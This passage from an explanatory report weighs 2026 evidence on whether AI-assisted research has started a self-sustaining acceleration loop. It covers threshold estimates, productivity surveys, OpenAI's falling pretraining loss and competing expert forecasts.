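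Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI that companies use internally for research. If superintelligence requires real-world deployment first, the public will see it coming. But a company could use its models for software, mathematics and chip design without releasing them or selling anything that would show outsiders how good they had become.

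## Whether the loop is already speeding up

During 2026, AI companies published figures on how much AI helps their researchers and how fast their models are improving. Several of these figures show an acceleration, but that can happen without a feedback loop. AI could double the speed of research once without speeding it up any further, and a company can progress faster by buying more chips.

### A threshold for the loop

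In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

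In their model, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if:

r · p · q > 1

Here r is the return to research, p is the percentage by which research effort grows when AI gains one point on the index, and q is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort (which includes both chips and people) had each roughly tripled every year. They set q at 6.5 because a model's score rises by about 6.5 when its training compute grows by a factor of e, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. So p has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

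Doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research effort. If r is 1, that is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Anthropic would therefore have passed the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than 15% more productive.

To estimate the real value of p, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. There was no conclusive evidence of any gain in early 2025, so they spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

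### How far the calculation could be wrong

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain also describes how much faster people work, and research needs chips as well as labour. If labour makes up a third of research, as in the estimate they cite, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort 1.6-fold under a standard formula, or only 3% per point.

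The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the same calculation for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, on the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
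| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (the central case) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software, estimated in 2026 | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. Under the first estimate, which may be closer to what happens when training runs stop growing, the loop would be far too weak. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold higher in every row.

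An average over all 16 points can also understate the recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect p to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased AI's usefulness in research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the recent rate would be ln 4 / 8, or about 17% a point, slightly above the central threshold.

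Another way to estimate p doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that a gain of one index point is worth the same as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives p. If the share is 10%, p is at most 3%. For p to reach 15%, the share would have to be about half using the higher figure, and no realistic share would be enough using the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, and the trade-off estimate comes from two separate studies of older models.

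### How much AI helps researchers

The published productivity figures measure different things, and none measures p. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's survey. Both surveys asked people to judge how productive they would have been without AI, which gets harder the longer they have relied on it.

Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This count doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but it doesn't translate into eight times as much research, because engineers write more code for less important purposes when code takes less effort to write. In METR's *Notes* (2026), a collection of informal research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents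 alone more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not publish the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%. The company presumably expanded this use because it found the agents valuable, but the figure measures research inputs, not research results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the increase also means research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed.

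Figures on how much work AI does without close supervision are more relevant to messy tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. The share grew very fast, but that 26% may be the easiest and least messy part of the work. If most of the rest is messy, the share could level off well before 100%.

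Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not reached the threshold by September, and think that newer systems were probably approaching it.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR gained unusual access to unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Outsiders can check little of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

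*留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the abilities of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's researchers considered AI's help with research a likely cause but could not rule out others.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes one of these other causes, reinforcement learning, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed once, when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to explain that. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI labour had caused a second acceleration, the best models overall should be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024,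 but each company sped up only once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first part of this account by dating a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, about when reasoning models were emerging.

Tom Davidson of Forethought takes METR's findings closer to face value. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he divides the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. If progress has sped up, at least one link must be stronger than expected. On nostalgebraist's account it would be the third, because reinforcement learning turned out to produce large gains for the effort spent on it.

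Davidson thinks AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, and he believes this rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. The shortage could still begin to matter later, which he had always considered more plausible. At an elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier table, research effort can almost double before extra labour stops helping, so even a strict limit could allow a speed-up almost as large as this one. He concludes that full automation of AI research will probably come sooner than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable".

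### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking new data are about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate", which is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test set.

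On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that companies use this measure in shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). The probability given to a typical correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 48% with the unreleased model.

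Most of the recent fall in loss came within a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is high largely because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to the unreleased model, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

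Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. That change can't easily explain a bend that came almost two years later, however. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

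### More chips, better data or AI labour

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives the simplest explanation, which is that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained larger models on chips it already had. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but treats it as the default explanation.

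Loss has fallen this fast before without AI systems doing the research. OpenAI cut it by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as it falls in six months at the recent rate, and did so before useful coding agents existed.

Better data is another possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used up to 10^19 operations per run, far below what companies use, and measured ability on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data counts as software progress, so this explanation fits a software loop if AI did a good part of the work on the data. The public datasets in the experiment date mostly from before AI could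 do that much of the work.

OpenAI's test set consists of the company's own code, and models could get better at predicting that code without becoming better researchers in general. If a company adds more code to its training data, its models will predict code better, even if they improve little at anything else. If AI agents wrote some of the code in the test set, later models may also predict it well because they learned from similar AI-written code.

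The evidence for AI labour is more direct but more anecdotal. 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher's idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested changes. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%.

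The timing suggests that AI labour didn't start the fall. OpenAI must have done most of the research for its March 2026 model before then, when its agents were weaker still. AI labour is a more plausible cause of the improvements since the summer. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, of METR, as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. That is evidence against extra chips being the main cause, but human researchers could also have produced the efficiency gains.

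### What lower loss means for messy work

OpenAI's data suggest that pretraining sped up in 2026, as Greenblatt had expected. If he is also right that research taste comes mostly from pretraining, AI should soon get better at judgement calls that developers can't score, without anyone having to build practice tasks for them.

However, loss is a poor measure of this because it averages over every token, and most tokens in a program are routine. A model could become much better at recognising a hopeless experiment while its average loss on code hardly changed, or the reverse.

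The abilities that appeared as loss fell were mostly ones whose results can be checked. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's models gained powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once loss dropped below 0.8, and began solving one open mathematical problem after another at around 0.76. Pachocki suggests that a similar avalanche could happen in deep learning research. He is assuming that AI research is enough like mathematics for this to happen, which people who raise the objection from messy tasks deny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

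Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

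Direct tests of judgement are more informative, but their results so far are less impressive. In November, METR's staff still thought that none of the evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful. A company could test Greenblatt's idea by giving several base models the same reinforcement learning and comparing how well they choose experiments. If the models with lower loss made much better choices, then faster pretraining would be a serious answer to the objection.

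### Measurements that would settle more

OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. The table shows the results we would expect from this and two other measurements under each explanation.

| Main cause | Loss at equal training compute | Loss on text other than code | Later progress on a fixed stock of chips |
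|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Unchanged | Falls too | Slows sharply |
| Two years of human research applied at once | Lower | Falls too | Slows once the backlog is used up |
| More code in the training data | Lower on code | Falls little | Slows |
| AI labour | Lower | Falls too | Stays fast or speeds up |

Comparing models' loss at equal compute would distinguish software gains from hardware gains, but it wouldn't show how much of the software gain came from AI labour and how much from human research. Companies would have to report that. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because estimating the return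 to research requires that breakdown. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what to report.

Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could give some teams the new model a month before others and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. If AI improves only the parts that are easy to check, the speed-up will probably be temporary. Similar gains in new architectures would be much stronger evidence that messy work was no longer slowing the loop down.

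Inventions that help more in larger training runs make algorithmic efficiency harder to measure. If a company measured its progress over many years, much of the apparent gain from such inventions would really come from buying chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the distortion would be small. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether this is right.

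### Forecasts

People who have studied this evidence still disagree about what will happen and when:

- In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) whether the growth rate of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.
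- In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.
- In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help.
- In September 2026, Chan and colleagues extended recent trends and found that AI would complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative.
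- In November 2026, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in deep learning research could come as early as 2027.

The forecasts differ partly in their dates and partly in what they cover. If diminishing returns or a shortage of chips held back the automated researchers, Clark could be right about automation in 2028 and the superforecasters could be right that growth would not triple by 2029. The two earliest forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026. Clark and Pachocki have seen far more unpublished data than the superforecasters had, but they also help run companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress.

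None of these forecasts is conditional on a fixed stock of chips. Effective compute could grow three times as fast because companies built more data centres, and an AI could build its successor using far more chips than were used to train it. Even the most optimistic forecasts could therefore come true without a software-only explosion.
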